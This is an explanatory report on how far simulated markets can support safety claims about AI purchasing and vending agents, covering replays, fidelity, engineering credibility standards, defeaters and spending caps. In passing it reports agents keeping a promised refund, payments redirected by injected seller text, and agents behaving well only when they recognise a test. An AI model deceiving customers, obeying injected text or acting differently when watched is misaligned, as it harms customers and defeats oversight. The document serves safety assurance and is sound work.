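| Grok 4.3 | over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about half |
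| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The original incident showed only that such a failure was possible. The replay gives a rough failure rate for each model, although 25 refusals in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11% at the 95% confidence level.

A replay works best for testing a single decision made soon after the copy, such as whether to pay one refund. Over a simulated year, artificial events would again make up most of what the agent sees. The method also requires a real operating history, which the vending company lacks before its first deployment. The company could use the history of a shop run by people, but the agent might notice that it hadn't written the old messages.

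### Comparing levels of realism

The company could instead measure how much realism affects the agent's behaviour. It could present the same refund request in an openly announced simulation, in an ordinary simulated shop and in a copy of a real shop. If the agent handles the request honestly in the copy but not in the announced simulation, its misconduct probably depends on thinking that the customer isn't real. It would be more worrying if the agent were honest in the announced simulation but not in the copy, because that would suggest it behaves well mainly when it expects someone to check.

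Small differences take many trials to detect. The company needs about 430 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unpaid refunds from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. This is cheap if each trial is a single decision, but if each is a full simulated year, it would cost about $45,000 per version with GPT-6 Sol.

If the agent behaves the same way at every level, the company still has to check that the agent's beliefs about whether the market was real differed, because it might have recognised all three versions as tests. Even a clear trend in its behaviour may not continue into a real shop, where the agent would see evidence that no copy contains.

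Records from real shops could show whether agents behave differently in a simulated market. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company monitored seven real vending machines, with more than 500 human users, for deception, scams and other misbehaviour. A tester could run the same model with the same instructions in a simulated copy of those machines and compare how often it misled people. But misconduct may be harder to detect in the real machines, because a customer who never receives a $3.50 refund may not complain.

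## How much fidelity each kind of safety claim needs

How closely a simulated market must match the real one depends on what a company wants to claim about its agent. A simulated shop with crudely modeled customers may be good enough to show that an agent sometimes lies to suppliers, but useless for showing how much money the agent could lose.

### Five claims about an agent

| Claim | Fidelity it needs | Market example |
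|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | The steps leading to the failure could also happen in a real market | The agent refunds a purchase that never happened |
| Agent A is safer than agent B | The simulator's errors affect both agents about equally | A pays fewer false invoices than B |
| The agent lacks a dangerous ability | The agent has at least as much opportunity and reason to use the ability as it would in reality | The agent can't persuade rivals to fix prices |
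| The harm rate is below a number | Harmful situations arise about as often as in reality, and everyone responds to them as they would there | Fewer than 1 in 100 shop-years end in serious harm |
| The worst loss is below a number | Every costly sequence of events that could happen in reality can also happen in the simulator | The agent never loses more than $5,000 in a year |

Simulation is best at supporting the claim that a failure is possible, because one run can be enough. A real seller could write the kind of text that redirected a GPT-4o agent's payments in *Magentic Marketplace*, so it hardly matters that the rest of that market was unrealistic.

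A comparison of two agents can also survive a fairly poor simulator. Let k be an agent's real harm rate divided by its simulated one. Then

real rate of A ÷ real rate of B = (k for A ÷ k for B) × (simulated rate of A ÷ simulated rate of B)

If agent A does harm in 1% of simulated runs and agent B in 4%, A is also safer in reality unless the ratio of its real harm rate to its simulated one is at least four times B's. A simulator that halves every agent's harm rate leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can reverse if the error differs between agents, for example because A recognises the simulation and behaves well only there, or because A is so widely used that fraudsters have studied it and ignored B.

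To show that an agent lacks an ability, a tester can make the simulation easier than reality. If an agent told to form a cartel fails even with rivals who accept almost any proposal, it will probably fail with reluctant ones. But failure is only evidence of inability if the agent had the opportunity and tried. An ordinary *Vending-Bench* run has no rivals to write to, so it can't show whether an agent can fix prices, and an agent that recognises the test might fail on purpose. Public benchmarks don't cover every ability either. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight or self-replication.

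A claim about the harm rate needs much more fidelity, because the simulator has to get frequencies right, and even small daily errors can add up to a large one over a year. A tester who makes the simulated market harsher than the real one, to be cautious, may underestimate the harm rate. An agent that meets a dishonest wholesaler every week may become suspicious of all wholesalers and avoid a fraud that would catch it if it came once a year.

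The worst loss is even harder to establish by simulation. Suppose the largest loss in 50 independent simulated years is $1,800. The next simulated year has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding it, but the new record could be $1,900 or everything in the account. If the simulator leaves out a costly fraud, more runs won't reveal it. A spending cap enforced by the company's bank supports a claim about the worst loss much better, because the cap works whatever the agent or its counterparties do.

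### Does a failure tell more than a pass?

A simulated failure is not always stronger evidence than a simulated pass, even though a pass supports a claim of safety only if all five premises of the company's argument hold, while a failure only has to show one chain of events that could also happen in a real market.

However, a failure can come from the simulator rather than the agent. Caban gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, where faults in the checking program made agents look 28% worse at Chrome browser tasks than they were. Other errors make agents look better than they are. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, presumably because the correct result in those cases was to leave the bookings unchanged.

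Which result tells more depends on how often the simulator makes each kind of error. Let d be the probability that the agent fails the test if it has a particular flaw, and a the probability that it fails if it doesn't. Then

a failure multiplies the odds that the agent has the flaw by d ÷ a

a pass divides those odds by (1 − a) ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 30% and a is 2%, a failure multiplies the odds by 15, while a pass divides them by only 1.4. If d is 99% and a is 30%, a failure multiplies them by 3.3 and a pass divides them by 70. As long as d is larger than a, a failure is the stronger evidence exactly when

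a < 1 − d

A failed test in a simulator is stronger evidence than a passed one if the simulator misses real flaws more often than it produces false ones. This is probably true of most simulated economies when the flaw is a rare exploit, since ordinary simulated customers seldom look for one. It may well be false for a flaw like overstocking. A simulator can bring out that flaw in nearly every run, but if its demand formula is wrong, it can also cause overstocking that wouldn't happen in deployment.

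To find out whether a failure is an artefact of the simulation, a tester can list the steps that caused it and reproduce them in a more realistic setting. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund and never sent it. A tester could place the same complaint in a copy of a real shop's records. If the agent again promises the refund and keeps the money, the failure doesn't depend on the artificial shop.

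Other failures would disappear under different assumptions about customers. In an invented example, a shop buys cans for $1.00 each and sells ten a day at $2.00. An agent raises the price to $2.40. With the elasticities that AutoVend's designers chose, daily profit drops from $10.00 to between $7.40 and $9.04 if sales fall in proportion to the product's appeal. With an elasticity of 1.2, it would rise to about $11.25. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on an elasticity that the designers made up, so the tester would have to measure how real customers respond before blaming the agent.

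Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a failure whose cause was easy to isolate. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that checks new customers against sanctions lists, running it in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process. The agent missed two people on a United Nations list. A simulation then flagged the cause, a badly configured rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank could confirm this by putting real names through the rule, without having to trust any simulated customer. However, the account is only a few sentences long, and Tuan founded the company that develops the testing platform.

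A failure that doesn't recur in the realistic setting may still be real. An agent that cheats one customer in twenty has about a 28% chance of treating 25 customers in a row honestly.

### How engineers judge a simulation

Engineers have long divided this problem into verification, validation and uncertainty. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. Validation checks that the results match reality closely enough for the intended use. Uncertainty is how far off the results could be because of the model's assumptions, numerical errors or inputs. AutoVend could pass verification by applying its elasticities correctly every time, even though nobody has validated them.

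The best-developed framework for deciding how much of this is enough comes from the medical device field. It is V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) titled *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). ASME now lists it as VVUQ 40 among its current standards but still links to the 2018 edition (ASME, 2026). ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) adds a worked example about part of an artificial knee.

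*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard's steps. The user first states the question of interest, such as whether a new implant will break under a certain load, and the context of use, which is the role the simulation will play in answering it alongside any other evidence. The user then works out the model risk from these by considering model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the simulation carries compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

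A higher model risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible. The user sets goals for that evidence in advance, then carries out the verification and validation. Viceconti and colleagues stress that validation is impossible without a comparator, meaning real measurements to compare with the simulated ones. The last step is to check applicability, which is how close the conditions of that comparison are to those of the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues also warn that a more complex model isn't necessarily more credible, because it usually needs more inputs, and some of those may be very uncertain. The same is probably true of a simulated economy with a hundred customers who are described in detail but whose preferences nobody has measured.

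How credible a model needs to be depends on the claim it supports. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) used one model of how metal plates for broken ribs bend for two purposes. In the first, the model was the only evidence that adding screw holes wouldn't weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with a new shape. A wrong decision would harm patients equally in both cases, but the first use had a higher model risk because nothing else supported the decision. For the second use, they accepted errors of up to 10%.

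The model's bending results came within 5% of the physical tests, and it predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee didn't test a plate with extra holes, and even for something as simple as a metal plate, they limit their conclusions to this family of titanium plates in this bending test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted the approach in its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, lists the guidance's nine steps in slides of the same title. The manufacturer defines the question, the context of use and the model risk, then chooses the evidence, sets goals for it and explains why the plan should be enough. Finally, it carries out the plan, judges whether the results are adequate and writes a report. The question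 must be about the real world rather than the model, and it must not be too broad. Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad, and asking whether an agent is safe has the same problem.

The guidance covers models based on physics or on known mechanisms. It excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models, so a simulated customer played by a language model would not be covered. The FDA has applied the two parts of model risk, the model's influence and the consequence of an error, to machine learning in a draft guidance on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* reports one of the agency's examples, in which both are high because an AI model alone decides which patients in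 a drug trial can go home and which must stay in hospital because of a life-threatening side effect.

Similar rules exist in other industries. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, rates several aspects of a simulation's credibility, including its validation and the quality of its input data. EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows makers of fully automated vehicles to use virtual tests as part of the evidence for approval, but they must show that the simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing the tools' results with those of physical tests.

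### The steps applied to a purchasing agent

Suppose the vending company wants an agent to order all the stock for its machines. "Is the agent safe?" is too broad a question, so the company asks how likely the agent is to lose more than $5,000 in a year on goods that never arrive. For the context of use, it decides to run 3,000 simulated years with a mix of honest and dishonest wholesalers, and to combine the results with those from a trial period in which an employee approves every order.

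The model influence is then medium. It would be high if the company skipped the trial and relied on the simulation alone. The decision consequence is moderate, since a loss of $5,000 would hurt the company but not ruin it. If the same agent bought medicines for a hospital, an error would be far more serious, and the company would need better evidence even if the simulator were the same.

For verification, the company can run a test with a known answer. It replaces the agent with a script that orders one $24 case a week from a wholesaler that never delivers. If the recorded loss after 52 weeks is not $1,248, the program has a bug. The company should also confirm that a wholesaler labelled dishonest does cheat, since a language model playing the part may stay polite and deal honestly instead.

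To validate the simulator, the company needs to compare it with real orders. Suppose its records contain 1,000 past orders, of which 12 never arrived. That is a failure rate of 1.2%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.1%. If the agent places 1,000 orders a year at $150 each and deliveries fail independently, the probability of losing more than $5,000 in a year is less than one in a million at a failure rate of 1.2%, but about 0.5% at 2.1%. The company should therefore run the simulator at both ends of the range and report the worse result.

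The applicability check may cause the most trouble. The past orders came from human buyers, and the largest was for $800. If the agent can place a $4,000 order, the company has no record of how wholesalers treat orders of that size. It could collect more data or, more simply, cap the agent's orders at $800. The records also don't show how wholesalers respond to the agent's emails. The agent may be more trusting or more predictable than a human buyer, or may write more often.

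### Where the analogy with engineering fails

The last problem is that people can change their behaviour in response to the agent, so a simulation that was accurate when the company validated it can become inaccurate after deployment. For example, a wholesaler can notice that the agent never queries a delivery charge below $20 and add a charge of $19 to every order. This doesn't happen in a bending test, because a rib plate can't adapt to the engineers' choice of loads. Similarly, a tyre's grip on a wet road follows the same physics however many automated cars the manufacturer sells.

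Simulated patients are a closer comparison. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies V&V 40 to models used in developing closed-loop devices for critical care, which measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. The simulated patient has to respond to the device, just as a simulated market has to respond to an agent. Unlike a patient's body, though, a market includes participants who can gain by misleading the agent.

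The contrast is only partial, because pedestrians might learn that automated cars always stop for them and start crossing more boldly, and that behaviour would be as hard to validate in advance as a wholesaler's. Engineering standards also depend on the assumption that a test object behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside, which is reasonable for a metal plate but doubtful for an agent that can recognise a test.

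V&V 40 is still useful for the parts of a market that don't react strategically, such as delivery times, the shelf life of sandwiches and payment system failures. The FDA's guidance divides hybrid models in a similar way, covering their physics-based components but not their machine-learning ones. A company could validate simulated deliveries and stock against its records, and test for fraud separately by having attackers try to defraud the agent.

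### A proposal to certify agents by simulation

Tuan and Sanyal go further and propose making a simulated test a condition of deployment. The developer writes down what the agent may do, in which fields, under which rules and with how much independence. Software then generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and regulations. For each rule, the software writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. A language model grades the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios gets a certificate and can go into production. A senior person has to approve an agent that passes between 80% and 95%, and the system blocks any agent that passes fewer than 80%.

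The certificate applies to one version of the agent and expires after a set time, or sooner if the code, the model or the ontology changes. These limits are a sensible response to drift and to the habit of testing one agent and deploying another.

The pilot study tested the scenarios more than the certificate. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and checked them against 125 legal requirements. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built from invented customer types, a common commercial method. This advantage also appeared when two other language models wrote the scenarios. When the model was given only the agent's role and industry, its scenarios covered about 41%, which was not statistically significantly different from the ontology's result.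 The proposed certificate requires 95% coverage, about twice what the best method achieved.

Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents, such as a wrong legal threshold, to see whether the tests would catch them. With the ontology, the tests caught between 40% and 56% of the faults, depending on which model wrote the scenarios. Even if the tests never raised a false alarm, a pass would cut the odds that an agent has a given fault of this kind by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3. At these rates, a failure would be stronger evidence than a pass unless false alarms were also very common. Tuan and Sanyal don't report how often a fault-free agent fails.

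The paper acknowledges that its 95% and 80% pass marks are illustrative and that nobody has compared them with real incident rates. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. Tuan also designed both the ontology and the checklist used to judge it.

Better calibration would not solve every problem with the thresholds. The pass rate counts all failures equally, so a purchasing agent could fail five scenarios in a hundred, send the whole budget to a fake wholesaler in one of them, and still be approved. The pass rate also doesn't estimate the real harm rate, because the number of scenarios about a rule doesn't reflect how often the rule matters in practice. The study is decent evidence that starting from written regulations produces more relevant tests than starting from invented customers, but it provides no evidence yet that certified agents cause less harm.

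### Can validity be a single number?

Caban's paper, *Measurement Without Validity*, is sceptical of the scores themselves. It divides a test into three layers, each of which can fail: the tasks may not represent the ability they are supposed to measure, simulated people may not behave like real ones, and the grading may be wrong. Caban gives each layer a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

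total validity ≤ task validity × simulator validity × grading validity

If the layers have values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, their combined value is at most 0.42. Someone who looked only at the weakest layer, at 0.70, would greatly overestimate the test.

Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the layers fail independently, but he warns that they may share biases if all three use models from one developer. The estimates are also rough. He sets the task validity for τ-bench's retail tasks at 0.62 because a do-nothing agent passed 38% of tasks, but that result came from the airline tasks. He takes the simulator validity from the calibration errors that Seshadri and colleagues measured, which gives 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. He gives no number for the grading because a fixed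 program does it and there is no second grader to compare it with. He therefore can't calculate a total for τ-bench or any other benchmark he examines.

A test can be valid for one claim but not for another. If every agent passes the same 38% of tasks without doing anything, every pass rate is too high, but the ranking may still be right. A simulator with a total validity of 0.42 can still reveal a false refund that the agent would also pay in a real shop.

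Caban makes a stronger case about grading. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because harmful runs are usually rare. Two graders who each pass 95% of runs at random will agree on about 90% of them. Three language models checked Caban's classification and agreed closely with him on this point. They agreed with him much less on his broader claim that about 80% of the papers use agreement measures badly or not at all. Neither figure describes the whole field, because he chose the papers to illustrate different problems.

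Fixed grading programs have a different weakness. They can give the same wrong answer every time. A program that scores a simulated shop by its bank balance always gives the same balance the same score, but it won't detect that the agent kept Bonnie's $3.50.

Caban recommends running at least 50 matching tasks with both simulated and real people, separately for at least two groups of users, before relying on the simulated ones. The two sets of success rates should have an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if the simulated rates are all too high by the same amount. Caban admits that 0.70 is a round number chosen by convention. A simulator that met this standard would be a better basis for comparing agents or estimating how often they complete ordinary tasks. It would add little support for a claim about the largest possible loss, because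 50 ordinary tasks are unlikely to include a rare one in which the agent empties the account.

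## Arguing about the gap that remains

However carefully the vending company validates its simulator, simulated years will still differ from real ones, and an honest safety case has to include those differences. The company can do this by listing what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the safety case. For each defeater, the company must show how it has answered the doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

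*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as news that the same agent lost $60,000 to a fake wholesaler in another shop. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the simulator's logs might omit payments that wholesalers collect directly from the company's account. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, if no simulated wholesaler ever sends a false invoice, the agent could still be easy to cheat with one, even if the logs are accurate.

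Doubts about premises 2 to 5 undercut the step from clean simulated runs to a safe shop, so a longer clean record doesn't answer them. If the company wants its agent to do all the ordering, its list might include these:

| Premise | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Counterparties behave like the simulated ones | Real wholesalers may learn that the agent pays invoices without checking what arrived | People and several different models, all given the agent's instructions, try to get a false invoice paid and fail |
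| 3. The market responds as the simulated one does | Wholesalers may demand payment in advance once the agent starts placing large orders | Real quotes and payment terms from several wholesalers, for small and large orders |
| 4. Conditions stay within the tested range | A strike may delay deliveries by three weeks, when no run had a delay of more than one | New runs with longer delays, and an alarm that hands ordering back to a person if real delays exceed the tested ones |
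| 5. The agent behaves as it did in the simulation | The agent may check invoices carefully only when it recognises a test | Staff slip false invoices in among real ones, and the agent catches them as often as it did in the simulator |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three possible outcomes for a defeater. If the company refutes the defeater, it can be dropped. If the defeater turns out to be right, the company has to change the argument or the system. For instance, if a tester gets a false invoice paid, the company could make the payment software require a delivery record first. Any defeater the company can neither refute nor fix remains in the safety case as an accepted doubt. The paper treats a safety case as incomplete until every potential defeater has reached one of these outcomes, and advises teams to prioritize, since they rarely have time to address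 all of them at once.

Some defeaters concern the whole case. For example, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that somebody may have left out a hazard, or that personal bias may have affected the argument. A company that has promised its investors a shop without staff has a motive to find its own defeaters unconvincing, so it should ask someone outside the project to write a few. Engineers also describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them, according to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Defeater Cards* proposes a structured card for each one.

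Even a well-kept list contains only the doubts somebody thought of, and probably nobody would have listed the newsroom's forged board minutes. The company therefore also needs arguments that depend less on foresight.

### Measuring the gap on matched cases

The most direct way to find out how much a simulated pass is worth is to repeat the same cases in reality and count the failures. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this for AI agents that control smart homes. They measured how often a simulator approves something that then goes wrong:

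false clearance risk = probability that the real case fails, given that the simulated case passed

In the main comparison, a simulator called SimuHome had passed all 240 trials of switching a light on or off. Zhan and colleagues repeated the trials in a real home and checked four things each time: whether the change had registered when the command finished, whether the home's software reported the right state at a set time afterwards, whether a camera showed the right state at that time, and whether the light was in the right state once everything had settled.

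| Check in the real home | Failures in 240 simulated passes | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change registered when the command finished | 240 | 100% |
| Software reported the right state | 20 | 8.3% |
| Camera saw the right state | 42 | 17.5% |
| Light was right after settling | 0 | 0% |

The failures the camera recorded lasted less than a second. In a pilot, the agent turned a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. All five trials passed in the simulator, but the camera showed the light still on each time. This hardly matters for a lamp, but Zhan and colleagues point out that the same routine might be used to switch off a heater when nobody is watching the room.

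They relied on the camera only after checking that it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they discarded sessions in which dusk or bright sunlight spoiled the picture. They never counted missing evidence as agreement.

A second simulator caught no failures that SimuHome missed. Zhan and colleagues compared it with the stored results of 160 real trials, and its results matched SimuHome's in every case that both could evaluate. It couldn't evaluate the 40 trials with the shortest delay, because its clock moves in steps of a tenth of a second. Requiring a case to pass in both simulators would lower the false clearance risk on the camera check from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by giving up on that quarter of the cases.

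The measured failures helped predict new ones. Zhan and colleagues used them to build a table of risks, which they fixed before the test. They then applied it to a door sensor controlling a lamp, an arrangement they had not yet measured physically. In all eleven sessions, the table predicted failures better than a baseline that ignored which check was involved. However, a simple record of each device's usual delays did better than the table in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. The test also started from passes in the home's own software with virtual devices, not from passes in the simulator.

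The failure rates don't transfer from one building to another. In an office and a second home with different equipment, 200 trials produced no false clearances, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. The cameras in those buildings could not time changes of less than a second, so they could not be used to repeat the check that had caught the 42 failures.

Whether a purchase looks successful can also depend on when it is checked. The agent reports that it has ordered 40 cases of cola, the bank shows the payment, the cases arrive, and some weeks later the supplier can no longer dispute the bill. A simulator that stops at the payment will count orders that never arrive as successful. The company also needs its own check on deliveries, such as an employee who counts the boxes, because the agent's report is not independent evidence. Two simulators whose wholesalers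 run on similar language models may well agree because they share the same flaws.

In an invented example, the company follows 300 real orders whose simulated counterparts went well, and six of the real orders go wrong. The false clearance risk is about 2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.9%. These results support a claim about ordinary deliveries far better than any number of extra simulated years would.

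The 300 orders are much weaker evidence about fraud. A wholesaler who receives the same test order twice may remember the first one and become suspicious, whereas a lamp behaves the same way however often someone switches it. Most of the wholesalers were also not trying to cheat the agent, so the orders reveal little about one who starts looking for ways to cheat it next month.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

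A company without matched cases could make a cruder correction. Reid and colleagues suggest taking the failure rate p from the simulation and multiplying it by a safety factor n:

estimated real failure rate = p × n

They advise a smaller factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex simulation of the real world. Users choose n according to their confidence in the simulator.

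If the record is clean, p is zero and the estimate is zero for every n, so the company should multiply the upper bound instead. The factor then plays the same role as k in the ratio bound, and a company that chooses 10 has to defend the claim that real failures are at most ten times as common as simulated ones.

Past comparisons are the best grounds for such a claim. On τ-bench, the agent failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the simulator that most overstated its performance, while simulators that understated its performance had factors below one. A factor therefore applies only to one simulator, one agent and one kind of failure. A chain that had already put agents into twenty shops could compare the failure rate in each shop with the rate in its simulation and use the largest ratio it found, plus a margin. A company preparing its first shop has no such ratios. It may still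 choose a factor of 10, but it should state in its safety case that the number is a guess.

No factor covers an exploit that nobody has found yet. In the earlier example, an odd phrasing led to a false refund in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, and the number of customers who knew about it doubled every week. In the seventh week they made 64 claims, of which about 58 succeeded, in a shop that otherwise had about 385 conversations a week. About 13% of that week's conversations ended in a false refund, roughly 1,300 times the simulated rate. The ratio would have been higher a week later, and how high it gets depends on how fast the news spreads, which the simulator contains no data on.

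Even for rare failures within one organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions rather than many repetitions of normal conditions. A safety factor can reasonably allow for late deliveries or over-ordering, because the real rate is unlikely to multiply from one week to the next.

### Limits that hold whatever a wholesaler does

The company can limit what counterparties can take instead of predicting what they will do. It can do this with an exposure limit, an externally enforced cap on what an agent can spend, commit or lose.

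Suppose a company claims that its purchasing agent will not lose more than $50,000 to fraud in 90 days. The company has simulated 3,000 periods of 90 days, and none had such a loss. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the probability of such a loss in 90 days is below 0.1%, but only in the simulator.

The company then arranges for its bank to let no more than $2,000 a day leave the agent's account. An employee compares payments with deliveries, and any fraud comes to light and stops within five days. This gives

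loss per incident ≤ $2,000 × 5 = $10,000

The calculation contains no probabilities and doesn't depend on how honest or clever the wholesalers are, so it holds even if one of them fools the agent completely.

It does not yet establish the claim, though, because fraud can happen more than once. Over 90 days the bank's limit would let $180,000 through, and 25 days of total loss would use up the $50,000. The company also needs a rule that suspends the agent's account when the fifth incident is discovered. Five incidents cost at most $50,000, and overlapping frauds cost less because they share the daily limit. The suspension should be automatic, since a manager who blames each fraud on bad luck might allow a sixth.

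When the limit resets also matters. If it resets at midnight, a fraud that begins at 11:59 p.m. and stops 120 hours later draws on six days' limits and costs $12,000. Five such frauds cost $60,000, which makes the claim false. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period solves this.

The promise to stop every fraud within five days is harder to keep. A fake wholesaler who quotes two weeks for delivery can collect $2,000 a day for 14 days, or $28,000, before anyone expects a delivery. Two such frauds would cost $56,000. The company could instead give the agent a prepaid account with $10,000 in it and have the employee refill it only for goods that have arrived. Slow detection would then leave the agent short of money but would not increase the loss. If the company replaces stolen money at most four times in the 90 days, the total loss cannot exceed $50,000.

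Some frauds might never be discovered, such as a wholesaler delivering every case but adding a little to every bill. If such charges made up 5% of everything the agent spent, they could cost up to $9,000 in 90 days. The company could allow for this by suspending the agent after four incidents instead of five. But the 5% is an assumption about counterparties, so this part of the argument depends on how they behave.

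The limit also has to cover every way money can leave. In *Vending-Bench*, the agent gives wholesalers an account number to charge, so a cap on the payments it sends would miss the ones they collect. Credit and contracts are a bigger problem because they commit money before any of it moves. An agent that can sign a $60,000 supply contract can break the claim on its first day, before it pays anything. If the company runs ten such agents, each with its own limit, a trick that fools all of them can cost the company $20,000 a day, so it also needs a company-wide limit.

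Regulators already make similar demands of investment firms. A briefing on algorithmic trading from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) distinguishes soft blocks from hard ones. A soft block warns the trader, who may override it. A hard block must stop the order, and the trader must not be able to avoid it by splitting the order up, so ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the original order as well as to the smaller ones. Similarly, a cap of $2,000 per invoice would be useless to the vending company if the agent could pay ten invoices in an afternoon.

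People can also defeat a hard limit. The minutes that fooled the newsroom's supervising agent might persuade a hurried employee to ring the bank and raise the cap. Requiring two people to approve any increase would make this harder, but not impossible. Still, the company can test this control far more easily than it can test the honesty of every wholesaler. It can try to pay $2,001 and see whether the bank refuses, and send its own staff some forged minutes.

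Simulation is still useful with the limit in place. It can show how often a limit of $2,000 a day would block a legitimate order, and what the agent does when the bank refuses a payment. If the agent responds by promising suppliers money it can't send, the company would want to know before it opens the shop.

### Harms that cost the company nothing

A spending cap does not protect customers from an agent that deceives them. If the purchasing agent also answers customers' messages, it might say, without checking, that a snack contains no nuts, or it might promise a refund and keep the money, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Bonnie's $3.50. Neither would appear as a loss in the company's accounts, and withholding the refund would even leave the balance higher.

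The company can remove some opportunities for the agent to mistreat customers. For example, its payment system could send small refunds automatically, so the agent can't withhold them. For whatever the agent can still say, the company needs evidence of how often the agent deceives real customers. It could draw 300 real conversations at random and have someone compare each statement and promise with the company's records. If the conversations are independent and none contains a deception, the 95% upper bound on the deception rate is about 1% by the rule of three.

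The simulation gap doesn't affect this figure, because the customers, the agent and the market are all real. But the company could still get the figure wrong, because 300 messages from ten regular customers are closer to ten cases than to 300, and the checker may miss some deceptions. If the sample contains one deception, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 conversations with only that one deception to bring it back to 1%.

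Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the deception. In a shop with 20,000 conversations a year, that bound allows up to 200 deceived customers. That might be tolerable if the agent is too optimistic about when the cola will be back in stock, but not if it gives false answers about whether a product contains nuts. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 conversations with no deception, or a year and a half of trade. It would do better to stop the agent from answering any questions about allergies and have the software show the label instead.

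The bound also applies only to the agent and conditions that produced the sample, so it needs an expiry date like any other test result.

### Raising the limits in stages

Live evidence is risky to collect because the company must let the agent deal with real customers and suppliers. Staged live exposure reduces the risk by moving the agent into real use in steps, under exposure limits that the company relaxes as evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues recommend a sequence of this kind, from simple simulations to tests in a realistic but isolated environment, then a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous stage, the company should find out why before it continues.

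The purchasing agent could start with a limit of $500 a day. The bank would then release at most $45,000 over 90 days, so the $50,000 claim would hold even if nobody detected any fraud. The company could use those 90 days to measure how quickly its staff detect fraud, before relying on the five-day assumption at $2,000 a day. For example, it could plant 59 false invoices at random times. If the staff found every one within five days, the company could say with 95% confidence that they find at least 95% of such invoices in that time. This may not hold for real fraud, because real fraudsters may forge better invoices.

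Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear once people supervise the agent less. If an employee quietly corrects the agent's odd orders every morning, the pilot measures the agent and the employee together. So before raising a limit, the company should run the agent for a while with only the supervision it will have afterwards.

Financial regulators already require something close to this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 5 requires a firm to have a clear method for testing its algorithms, and a designated person to authorise each launch or substantial update. Article 6 requires the firm to check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's systems. Article 7 requires it to test in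 an environment separate from the one it trades in.

Article 8, on controlled deployment, then requires the firm to set limits before it launches the algorithm. The limits cover the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses.

The United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the EU. Article 10 of its version, in the chapter *General organisational requirements*, also requires annual stress tests. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Other articles require a way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and a counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. The suspension after five frauds would work much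 like this counter.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing still treats the EU's testing articles as the rules in force. The briefing is not binding, but it clarifies when firms should test again. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component as one such change, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A company that rewrites a sentence of its agent's instructions every week could easily end up with such an untested change.

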